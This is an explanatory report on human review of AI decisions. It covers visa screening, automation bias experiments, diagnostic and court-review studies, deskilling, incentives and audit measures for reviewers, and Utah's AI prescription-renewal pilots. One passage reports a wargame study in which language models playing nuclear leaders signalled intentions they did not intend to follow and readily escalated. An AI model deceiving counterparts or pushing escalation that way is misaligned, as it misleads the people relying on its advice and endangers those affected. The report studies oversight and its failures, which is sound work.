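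The applicant could quickly clear up the confusion if somebody told her about it, but she may receive only a general refusal or a notice that her case needs more processing. Former American diplomats Don Kilburg and Virginia Blaser argue that AI may organise information and speed up its flow but must never replace the officer's responsibility to judge. *Πώς η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη επηρεάζει το ποιος περνά τα σύνορα*, a Greek article in Dnews about their book, also warns that applicants may not learn how far automated tools shaped what the officer saw.

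Courts seldom correct such mistakes. Under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability, American judges generally do not review an officer's decision to refuse a visa. A narrow exception applies if the refusal burdens an American citizen's constitutional rights, but even then the government only has to give a reason that is legitimate on its face and offered in good faith.

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine strictly in 2024, in *Department of State v. Muñoz*. A consular officer had refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of Sandra Muñoz, an American citizen, citing only a broad provision about people who intend to break the law. During the lawsuit the couple learned that officials believed, partly because of his tattoos, that he belonged to the gang MS-13, which he denied. The court held that Muñoz had no constitutional right to have her husband admitted, so she could not obtain a review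 on that ground.

That case did not involve AI, but the same limits would apply if an officer relied on a faulty match. Unlike Uber in the Amsterdam cases, a consulate would rarely have to show what its staff had done.

### The student cases of 2025

The student cases of spring 2025, which are easily mistaken for an example of AI cancelling visas, involved two agencies with different powers. The State Department issues and revokes visas, which let a person travel to the United States and ask to enter. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, keeps the records of students' status once they are in the country. A student can lose a visa and still have a valid status.

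In court that April, a Homeland Security official testified that the agency had checked the names of about 1.3 million foreign students against an FBI crime database and found roughly 6,400 matches. ICE then ended the status records of thousands of students, some of whom had only a minor offence or a dismissed charge. Many students sued, and in late April the government said it would restore the records while it worked on a new policy.

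This was database matching. A program can look for the same name and date of birth in two lists without a learned model, and such a program would not count as AI under the American or Australian rules described above. Its matches still need review, because a match shows at most that a student appears in a police record. Somebody has to open the record to find out whether the charge led to a conviction and whether it affects the student's status. At 15 minutes each, 6,400 records would take 1,600 hours, or four 40-hour weeks for ten people. Individual review was therefore feasible for a large agency.

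In March 2025 Axios, citing senior State Department officials, reported on a department programme that would use AI to help review the social media accounts of student visa holders and would revoke the visas of those who appeared to support terrorist groups. The report does not establish what the AI contributed to any particular revocation, or that AI selected the students whose status ICE ended.

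### Officers with orders to refuse

An officer with a complete file and plenty of time can still be unable to change the outcome. This happened without any AI in January 2026, when the State Department suspended immigrant visas, which allow people to settle permanently, for citizens of 75 countries. It argued that immigrants from those countries were likely to need public assistance.

The law firm Fredrikson (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable ordering officers to refuse these applicants even if an individual assessment found them unlikely to depend on welfare. EB-5 Insights (2026) adds that interviews could still take place. An officer could therefore interview an applicant, conclude from her savings and job offer that she could support herself, and still have to refuse her.

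Suppose officers interviewed 100 such applicants and correctly identified the 60 who could support themselves. All 100 would still have received a refusal. A researcher who measured the officers' accuracy from their interview notes would rate them as excellent reviewers, even though their findings had no effect on the decisions.

Judge Jeannette Vargas of the federal district court in Manhattan struck the policy down on 21 August. *US judge strikes down policy suspending immigrant visa processing* (Singh and Raymond, 2026) reports that she found it "patently unlawful" because it exceeded Rubio's powers under the statute. She said Congress had given consular officers "exclusive authority and discretion" to decide whether an immigrant qualifies, as quoted in PBS News' *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas*. The plaintiffs challenged the general instruction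 to officers, which is easier to bring before a court than an officer's judgement of a single applicant.

A lawyer could make a similar argument against an order to refuse every immigrant whom a program flags, since that order would also take the decision away from the officer. But the ruling concerned immigrant visas and a ban based on nationality, and a court might treat a flag based on an applicant's own conduct differently.

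Days after the ruling, the State Department paused or rescheduled immigrant visa interviews worldwide while it trained officers to assess applicants, including whether they were likely to need public benefits. Khaama Press' *US Pauses Visa Appointments Worldwide* describes these changes as separate from the ruling. The plaintiffs' lawyers disagreed and filed an emergency motion to enforce the ruling, according to the Legal Aid Society (2026). During such a pause, an officer's authority does little for applicants who can't get an interview.

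### Aircraft, cadets and diplomats

The experiments on human review closest to diplomacy come from military target identification. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. How people used the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

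This is a reason to be careful with short training courses. A course that teaches a little about AI to a diplomat who knew nothing about it might make her more likely to follow an AI's errors. The experiment can't confirm this, because it trained no one and only compared people who already had different backgrounds. People who choose to learn about AI may differ from those whose ministry sends them on a course.

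In a 2025 study at West Point, the US Army's academy, 236 cadets completed a target identification task. Cadets are closer to national security professionals than the general public is, but they are still students and are training for a profession other than diplomacy.

Participants in such a test look directly at the evidence and make one choice, whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and the experimenter knows the right answer. A diplomat who reviews a summary has to check dozens of claims against documents that may not be on her screen, and nobody may ever tell her what she missed. But she also knows her subject, perhaps after years in the country, and can telephone the embassy. These differences could make her better or worse at catching errors than the participants, so the experiments do not measure how often diplomats would catch them.

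### Advice in a simulated crisis

Research on crises has mostly examined what language models choose, not whether officials would notice a bad choice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

The models reasoned about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled intentions they did not plan to follow. They readily escalated to nuclear use, although all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Even under acute pressure, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and the most any did was reduce the level of violence.

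If models show the same pattern when they advise officials, the reviewer's hardest task will be to notice what is missing. Suppose a model writes a memo giving an ambassador three well-argued responses to a naval incident, all involving some show of force. She can check the facts and find no mistake. To notice that the memo omits a quiet concession, she has to think of that option herself, perhaps after the memo has led her to treat the incident as a contest of resolve.

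The simulation does not show that this would happen. The models acted as leaders in an invented conflict, and they may behave differently when asked for balanced advice. No official reviewed their choices. To test human review, researchers would have to give experienced diplomats the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare the options the diplomats considered. They could also remove a sensible option from some of the advice and count how often the diplomats added it themselves.

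## What turns human review into a formality, and which remedies have been tested?

A reviewer can have full authority to overrule a machine and still let its errors through. Insurers' doctors reportedly signed denials in about a second each, consular officers had orders to refuse applicants who qualified, and most participants in the heart-sound study did not notice that the system had broken down. These reviews failed for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

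### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists to reduce risk and propose four conditions a person must meet to reduce it.

The person needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button offers only a "pseudo-option". She also needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose an action that would avert it. The third requirement is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who hasn't slept lacks it, as does someone whose job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means she must want to do the job properly. A racist admissions officer, for example, could use the override to make a fair ranking unfair.

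On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A radiologist who has the time, knowledge and power to correct a report but doesn't bother is responsible for the error. If the hospital gives her 15 seconds per scan, she lacks epistemic access and isn't responsible for what she had no chance to see, even if she signed the report. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

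Their framework also divides the work among several people. A radiologist can correct one report, a developer can watch for a decline across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer can demand that the hospital retrain the system. Even careful review of individual cases can't replace the work of the developer and the compliance officer.

An organisation can assess its own human review by checking whether reviewers have enough time, independent information, competence and authority, what incentives they face, and whether they stay vigilant when errors are rare.

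### Time

A reviewer who has no time to open the evidence can only judge whether the output sounds plausible. Some of the clearest figures on this problem come from a court where lawyers review debt collectors' requests without AI.

If a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court may grant without hearing the other side. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys check these requests against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the attorneys spend four minutes on each case, or about four seconds a page, as the files average 55 pages.

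The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a serious defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented judgment. In 10%, another defect should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

The study's research assistants took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. The court sends its staff up to 30,000 such requests a year, which take about 2,000 hours to review at four minutes each and would take about 7,050 at 14.1 minutes. The court, the largest trial court in the United States, would therefore need roughly two and a half more full-time attorneys to review the requests carefully.

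The same project shows that people can find these defects. Law students working without AI, with up to ten minutes per case, rejected the request in 8 of the 11 reviews where a serious defect should have prevented judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had such a defect. The students also had training and an explicit checklist, and they knew they were in a study, so time alone doesn't explain the difference.

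Giving reviewers more time isn't always enough, as the experiments with unhurried physicians showed. It may also be too expensive, and then the organisation has to choose which outputs to check. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

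Workshop participants preferred to look for points the AI tended to award wrongly, to concentrate on borderline answers, or to check the tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The last method would find errors only by luck, since there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to be concentrated in those tests. Schools should therefore decide what teachers check rather than leave the choice to each teacher. The workshops don't show which method catches the most errors, because they explored how people approach the task and what support they want.

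### Independent information

Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs evidence beyond the model's conclusion to check it against, and has to read that evidence without being swayed by the conclusion. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The score acts as an anchor, so the judge notices facts that fit it more readily than facts that don't.

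One common remedy is to have the model explain its answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnoses, including its real mistakes, in one of three formats.

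| What the radiologist saw | AI's main diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the AI's main diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

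The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, but the last column gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because asking the model to reason step by step also made it right more often. If everyone followed it, one more correct suggestion in 20 could account for up to five of the 7.2 percentage points by which the step-by-step group beat the diagnosis-only group.

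The researchers checked for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this restriction also removed the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

Showing reviewers alternatives does not necessarily make them more critical. Radiologists who saw lists of five options followed a wrong first choice most of the time, perhaps because it seemed to have been chosen over four others. The cases in which the first choice was wrong differed between formats, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

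Sterz and colleagues describe a different kind of list, which has done better. In a method called conformal prediction, the model gives a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person must choose from the set. This made the final decisions more accurate on certain tasks, but the reviewer can't correct a set that leaves out the right answer.

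Another remedy is to link each statement to its evidence. Worledge and colleagues built a "Default Assistant" for the Los Angeles court using the language model GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it looks for relevant passages, confirms that they appear in the file, and then writes a recommendation that cites them. The reviewer can open the cited page before deciding.

The researchers gave 66 law students 12 cases each and randomly decided who would have the assistant. Those who had it judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time over each. They did much better at spotting claims for too much money, but the other gains in finding defects were small:

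| What the defect should have led to | Reviews with such a defect | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| A correction first | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Much of the overall gain came from fewer false objections. In cases with no defect that would stop a judgment, students working alone wrongly found one 18% of the time, compared with 9% for students using the assistant. This reduction benefits creditors with valid claims at least as much as it benefits debtors.

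The students sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though these differences may be due to chance. This is better than the average human-AI combination in the analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. A likely reason is that checking a quoted payment date takes seconds, while finding it in 55 pages takes minutes.

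No group saw the recommendations without the citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed. As with the summary of embassy cables, citations are also more useful for spotting false claims than for spotting omissions.

Cognitive forcing has reviewers judge the case before they see the AI's answer, so the answer can't anchor their judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar procedures, such as making people wait for the AI's answer, on a task about replacing ingredients in meals. Participants who used these procedures followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the AI's answer with an explanation. However, they liked the most effective designs least, and the procedures helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others. Sterz and colleagues also describe the effect as partial and say it comes with lower acceptance of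 the system.

In the heart-sound study, by contrast, participants who judged first did no better, because they often gave up a correct answer after seeing the system's wrong one. Recording a judgement first helps only if the reviewer has some reason to stand by it. The method Berger and colleagues proposed avoids this problem by sending disagreements to a second person, so the first reviewer has no chance to change their answer.

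### Competence

Reviewers usually learned to judge the work by doing it, and automation takes away that practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and on flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who must take over when something goes wrong. Operators' skills fade when they don't use them, but they need to be better than average to handle a fault.

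Bainbridge thought that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run the plant by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Similarly, a trainee who has never read a mammogram without software lacks the experience of a radiologist who read them for 20 years before it arrived.

Deskilling is the loss of skill through relying on a system, and a study of colonoscopy seemed to show it happening within months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the physician found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%,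 a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Each of the 19 physicians had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience. The researchers commented in The Hospitalist that a fall of this size in several centres "points to a genuine change in behavior".

The study was observational, and the researchers acknowledge that other differences between the two periods could have affected the result. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload may explain the fall. The study had no comparison centre working without the software over the same months. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though adjusting for age did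 not remove the effect.

The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance would tend to produce the same pattern, since a centre with an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three. Doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these matter more for cancer.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. The physicians may have kept the skill but searched less carefully after getting used to the software's help. That would be easier to reverse than losing the skill, but in the meantime patients examined without the software would be no better off.

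Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Physicians at the Polish centres happened to get similar practice. The date of each examination determined whether the software was on, and they did almost half of the later colonoscopies without it. If the software caused the fall, that much unaided practice did not prevent it.

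Training is the usual remedy for a lack of competence, but its results are mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training later became better at identifying them. They also report Green's (2022) finding that the benefits of training are inconsistent. Skitka and colleagues taught participants about automation bias in a later version of their flight simulation. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

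That difference makes sense because a reviewer who has been warned that instructions may be wrong can check each one as it appears, but nothing prompts her to act when the system stays silent. Training on known errors is also limited because, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosing problems, and noted that the most reliable systems may need the most training because their operators get so little practice.

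### Authority

A reviewer without authority has no reason to look closely. The consular officers with orders to refuse are an extreme case. More often, reviewers have the authority but using it is impractical. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a reviewer is permitted to act and whether acting is feasible, given the effort, cost and delay involved. An override that requires two supervisors and a form will be rare even if everyone is permitted to use it.

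*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less closely connected to the crash than those who had one, and felt they knew less about the situation. If the same happens at work, taking away a reviewer's authority may also weaken her sense that she understands the case well enough to object. However, the experiment measured what people felt, not how many errors they caught.

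Sterz and colleagues recommend that designers give people a real choice and the ability to prevent a bad outcome. What this requires depends on the system. They say a factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applicants, it might be enough if the reviewer can disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that, because they shared responsibility, neither would feel responsible. In the flight simulation that tested training, two-person crews made both kinds of automation error as often as people working alone.

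### Incentives

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) uses a thyroid case to show how overriding an AI can bring a clinician more work and legal risk than accepting its advice. Suppose an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and concludes that it is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. To reject the flag, she must document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, she may be liable for the delay. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, but nobody is likely to blame her for ordering it.

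She could therefore follow advice that she believes is wrong. This isn't automation bias, because she hasn't changed her mind, so training against it wouldn't help. Employers can make the problem worse by rewarding speed, and Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that favour quick acceptance of the AI's output.

Making reviewers answer for their decisions can help or harm, depending on what they must answer for. In another of Skitka and colleagues' flight experiments, students made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But Sterz and colleagues expect that if reviewers must file a report only when they override the system, some will accept outputs they should reject.

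A hospital could remove the imbalance by asking physicians for a one-line reason whether they agree with the software or override it, or by having a colleague check a random sample of both kinds of decision. It could also promise to defend physicians who override the software on reasonable grounds. These remedies follow from the mechanism, but none of the experiments described here tested them.

A reviewer's other duties can also create an incentive. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must choose the best job candidates and also ensure that the software treats everyone fairly. These duties conflict if the manager can correct an unfair ranking only by interviewing people who look weaker on paper. Assigning the duties to different people would remove the conflict.

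### Vigilance when errors are rare

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Their minds also wander more when the machine seems to be working well. A review by Gouraud (2017) describes people filling the time that automation saves with thoughts unrelated to the task. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong for months may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness", because skipping checks has had no bad consequences.

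Organisations often respond by requiring reviewers to leave a record, such as a click or a signature. Plant managers in Bainbridge's time made operators keep a log for the same reason, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Sending reviewers only the doubtful outputs is more promising, because errors are less rare among those. In Yorke's experiment with questions to British prime ministers, a single review rule flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on the details. Her figures can also be used to estimate how many errors would have reached a reviewer.

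With the default configuration, the model disagreed with human coders on 30.4% of the questions. The rule flagged 36.0% of the outputs, and the model agreed with the coders on 83.6% of the outputs it didn't flag. It follows that the flagged outputs contained about 65% of all the errors, and that more than half of them were wrong, which would have been often enough to keep a reviewer alert.

When the prompt asked the model to reason before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9% of the outputs. The model was about as accurate as before, so even a perfect reviewer could have corrected at most about 3% of its errors. Yorke points out that the score may have come from text before the final answer, in which case it did not measure confidence in that answer. An office could easily make the same mistake and never notice, since its reviewers would do well on the few cases they received.

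Another remedy is to plant known errors among the real outputs and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. This keeps errors from becoming too rare, and reviewers learn at once when they have missed a planted one.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because the operator will stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Suppose a model gives the wrong mark to 1% of essays and the school plants two more wrong marks in every 100 essays, so the teacher sees three times as many errors. If she doesn't know that most of them are planted, she may conclude that the model is much worse than it is and start changing correct marks.

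The school could reduce this risk by telling teachers that it plants errors and by revealing each one as soon as the teacher has decided. It would also have to remove every planted error before the marks go out. In the experiments with errors planted on mammograms, in diagnoses and in marks, researchers measured how many errors people caught, but did not test whether people who expect planted errors catch more real ones.

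### Does bad review count against review itself?

The law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Other critics doubt that requiring human review protects anyone.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Yorke summarises him as arguing that such policies often assume reviewers have abilities that need to be shown empirically. Such a policy can do harm as well as fail, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. For example, an agency that buys a poor fraud detector can answer objections by pointing to the official who checks the detector's results.

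Green would put the burden on institutions rather than individual reviewers. Before relying on human oversight, an agency would need evidence that people can oversee the system in question, and the public would have a chance to examine the agency's case. At present, the law usually requires a reviewer before researchers have found out what reviewers can do.

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar argument about healthcare in a viewpoint in the medical journal The Lancet. In its summary, which *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces, they call human review "more … symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three reasons. First, AI can spread existing inequalities on a scale that no reviewer could correct. Second, a single reviewer overlooks harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. A clinician who sees one such person a month,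 for example, is unlikely to notice that the software often fails such patients. Third, clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly.

The last point is especially serious in poorer countries, where a clinician may have very many patients and few tests. A rule that depends on someone always being free to check the AI is unrealistic there. Penda Health's arrangement in Kenya, in which the AI checks the clinician, at least doesn't require an extra reviewer.

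Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one input among several in their deliberations, that communities have the power to suspend harmful systems, and that the organisations that design and deploy AI take over liability from clinicians. The third proposal would directly address the endocrinologist's problem. But the viewpoint presents an argument, not measurements, and the evidence on clinicians is more varied than the word "symbolic" suggests. In several experiments, clinicians caught few of the AI's errors, but they caught about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses printed by electrocardiogram machines.

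A defender of human review can reply that these failures come from badly organised reviews. Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a paper that lists knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene as the conditions for effective review. It recommends building these conditions into purchasing, deployment and monitoring rather than depending on each clinician's vigilance. The Los Angeles results support this reply, because inexperienced students found most of the serious defects when they had time, training and a checklist. The court's failure to find them therefore doesn't show that people can't do the task.

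The reply is weaker where better conditions can't fix the problem. Bainbridge noted that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person checking it has an impossible task. She may be able to tell whether a decision is acceptable, but not whether it is the best one. A competent reviewer may also become less effective over time, as the case of the Polish physicians suggests.

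Both sides could agree that an organisation should have to show that its review works, but they differ on what should happen until it does. Green would make the agency produce evidence before deploying the system, while the EU AI Act accepts a suitably designed system and suitably qualified staff. Green's approach seems safer because good review is expensive and reduces the savings that made the AI attractive. An organisation that has already deployed the system therefore has a reason to let reviewers spend less time on each case, and nobody outside will notice unless someone measures the results.

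### Signs an auditor can measure

To compare how often staff override the AI with how often it is wrong, an auditor first needs to know its error rate. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes one way to measure this, called silent deployment, in which the AI runs on real cases but staff don't see its output. The hospital then compares the output with what happened to the patients. Later, independent experts can judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer.

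If the override rate is lower than the error rate, reviewers must be missing errors. The share of errors they catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override 2% of its outputs, they catch at most a fifth of its errors, even if every override is correct.

A higher override rate is much weaker evidence of careful review, because reviewers may be overriding correct outputs. Reviewers who know the rate is monitored can also raise it by changing a few marks by a single point. A rate that looks suspiciously low may be right if the model has improved since the last measurement.

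Reviewers who approve a 55-page file in ten seconds haven't read it. Average times can hide this because a few long reviews offset many instant ones, so an auditor should look at the whole distribution of time per case. Records of which documents the reviewer opened are even more informative.

A quick review can still be careful if the case is simple or the evidence is on the screen. Law students with the Default Assistant were faster and more accurate than those without it, so an auditor who took speed as a sign of carelessness would have wrongly preferred that they work without it. Long review times can also mislead, because they only show how long a file was open. A reviewer who must spend at least two minutes on each case can open the file and do something else.

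The **catch rate on planted errors** is the most direct measure, because the auditor knows which outputs are wrong. Auditors need to report it with the false-correction rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. The formula for the final error rate shows how much she could raise that rate when the model is accurate.

The result also depends on how the errors were chosen. A crude mistake, such as a left-hip X-ray in a report on the right hip, inflates the catch rate. If the planted errors are all false statements, the test doesn't measure whether reviewers notice omissions. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, or warn each other when a test is under way. Using the model's own past mistakes would make the test more realistic, but only mistakes that somebody has already noticed can be used.

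A rise in successful appeals against one office's decisions, or in one kind of case, is a good reason to re-examine the files. The reversal rate can mislead, because reversals may rest on new evidence and appeal bodies may defer to the original decision.

A low number of reversals is even harder to interpret. Only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court respond, so challenges would reveal very few defective judgments. Appeals also reveal errors in only one direction. A patient may appeal when an insurer wrongly refuses treatment, but nobody appeals against a treatment the insurer should have refused, an overly generous mark or a visa issued on a forged document.

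## Why keep a human reviewer if the model is more accurate?

The argument for removing the reviewer has three premises: the model makes fewer errors than she does, her changes lower accuracy on balance, and the delay and cost of review also harm people. Each may hold for some tasks and not others. Even where all three hold, the conclusion follows only if accuracy and speed are the reviewer's only purposes.

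### The argument for removal

The best-known evidence that a model can outperform physicians comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial run in late 2023. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

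The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, run three times on the same cases, had a median score of 92%. Its estimated advantage over the unaided physicians was 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30.

This supports the premise that the model makes fewer errors, at least on these six cases. It is weaker evidence that physicians make a model's answers worse, because they typed their own questions into a chatbot rather than reviewing the answers that scored 92%. Those answers came from a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test why physicians failed to benefit. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the trial as support for diagnosis without a physician, partly because clinicians had already selected and summarised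 the facts of each case.

The Spanish trial by Cusacovich and colleagues (2026) comes closer to testing review, since physicians saw the assistant's suggestions. In the 140 assisted consultations, copying its main suggestion every time would have produced 89 correct diagnoses, ten more than the physicians reached. However, the assistant's only input was the physicians' conversations with simulated patients, so it could not have made those suggestions without the physicians' questions.

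Human review does not always lower accuracy, even when the model is more accurate than the reviewer. The quiz players described earlier, for example, outscored the best AI on their team. An organisation has to measure the effect of review for each task.

Some people who run hospitals support the premise about delay and cost. At a conference in April, Michael Pfeffer, the chief information and digital officer of Stanford Health Care, said that keeping a human in the loop was not feasible or necessary in every instance. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine told the same panel that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there are "not enough humans", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. The shortage may get worse. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)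 reports that Intermountain Health, a large hospital system based in Utah, expects up to 40% of the people who provide care today to have retired by 2035.

Suppose physicians review 1,000 prescription renewals and stop three unsafe ones, but the wait for review leaves 40 patients without their blood pressure pills for several days. Review might still be worthwhile if the three errors were dangerous, but a hospital that counted only the errors would overlook the missed doses.

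### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one. In October 2025 the state signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, which can be extended once by up to a year. State and federal law technically do not let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

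The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician. The software covers about 190 common drugs, excludes controlled substances, and cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one.

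Human review decreases as the pilot proceeds. In October 2026, Utah approved a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne creams and gels, including for patients who have never had them (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026).

| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A physician reviews before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
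| A physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A physician checks a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so it had tested the software's recommendations but not yet tested removing the reviewer.

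In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information about the rest, which then went to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The software sent the other 28% of requests to a physician, who considered the referral too cautious about a third of the time.

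The 97% figure is generous because only one of two approvals was needed. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and were reviewing decisions the software had already made, so automation bias could have raised their agreement. The results also don't show how often independent physicians would agree with one another about ordinary renewals. The state has started an independent review.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The pilot has not yet shown that faster renewals make patients healthier.

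Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it took effect, and in April it called for the program's suspension. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. The state kept the program but dropped two drugs from the list.

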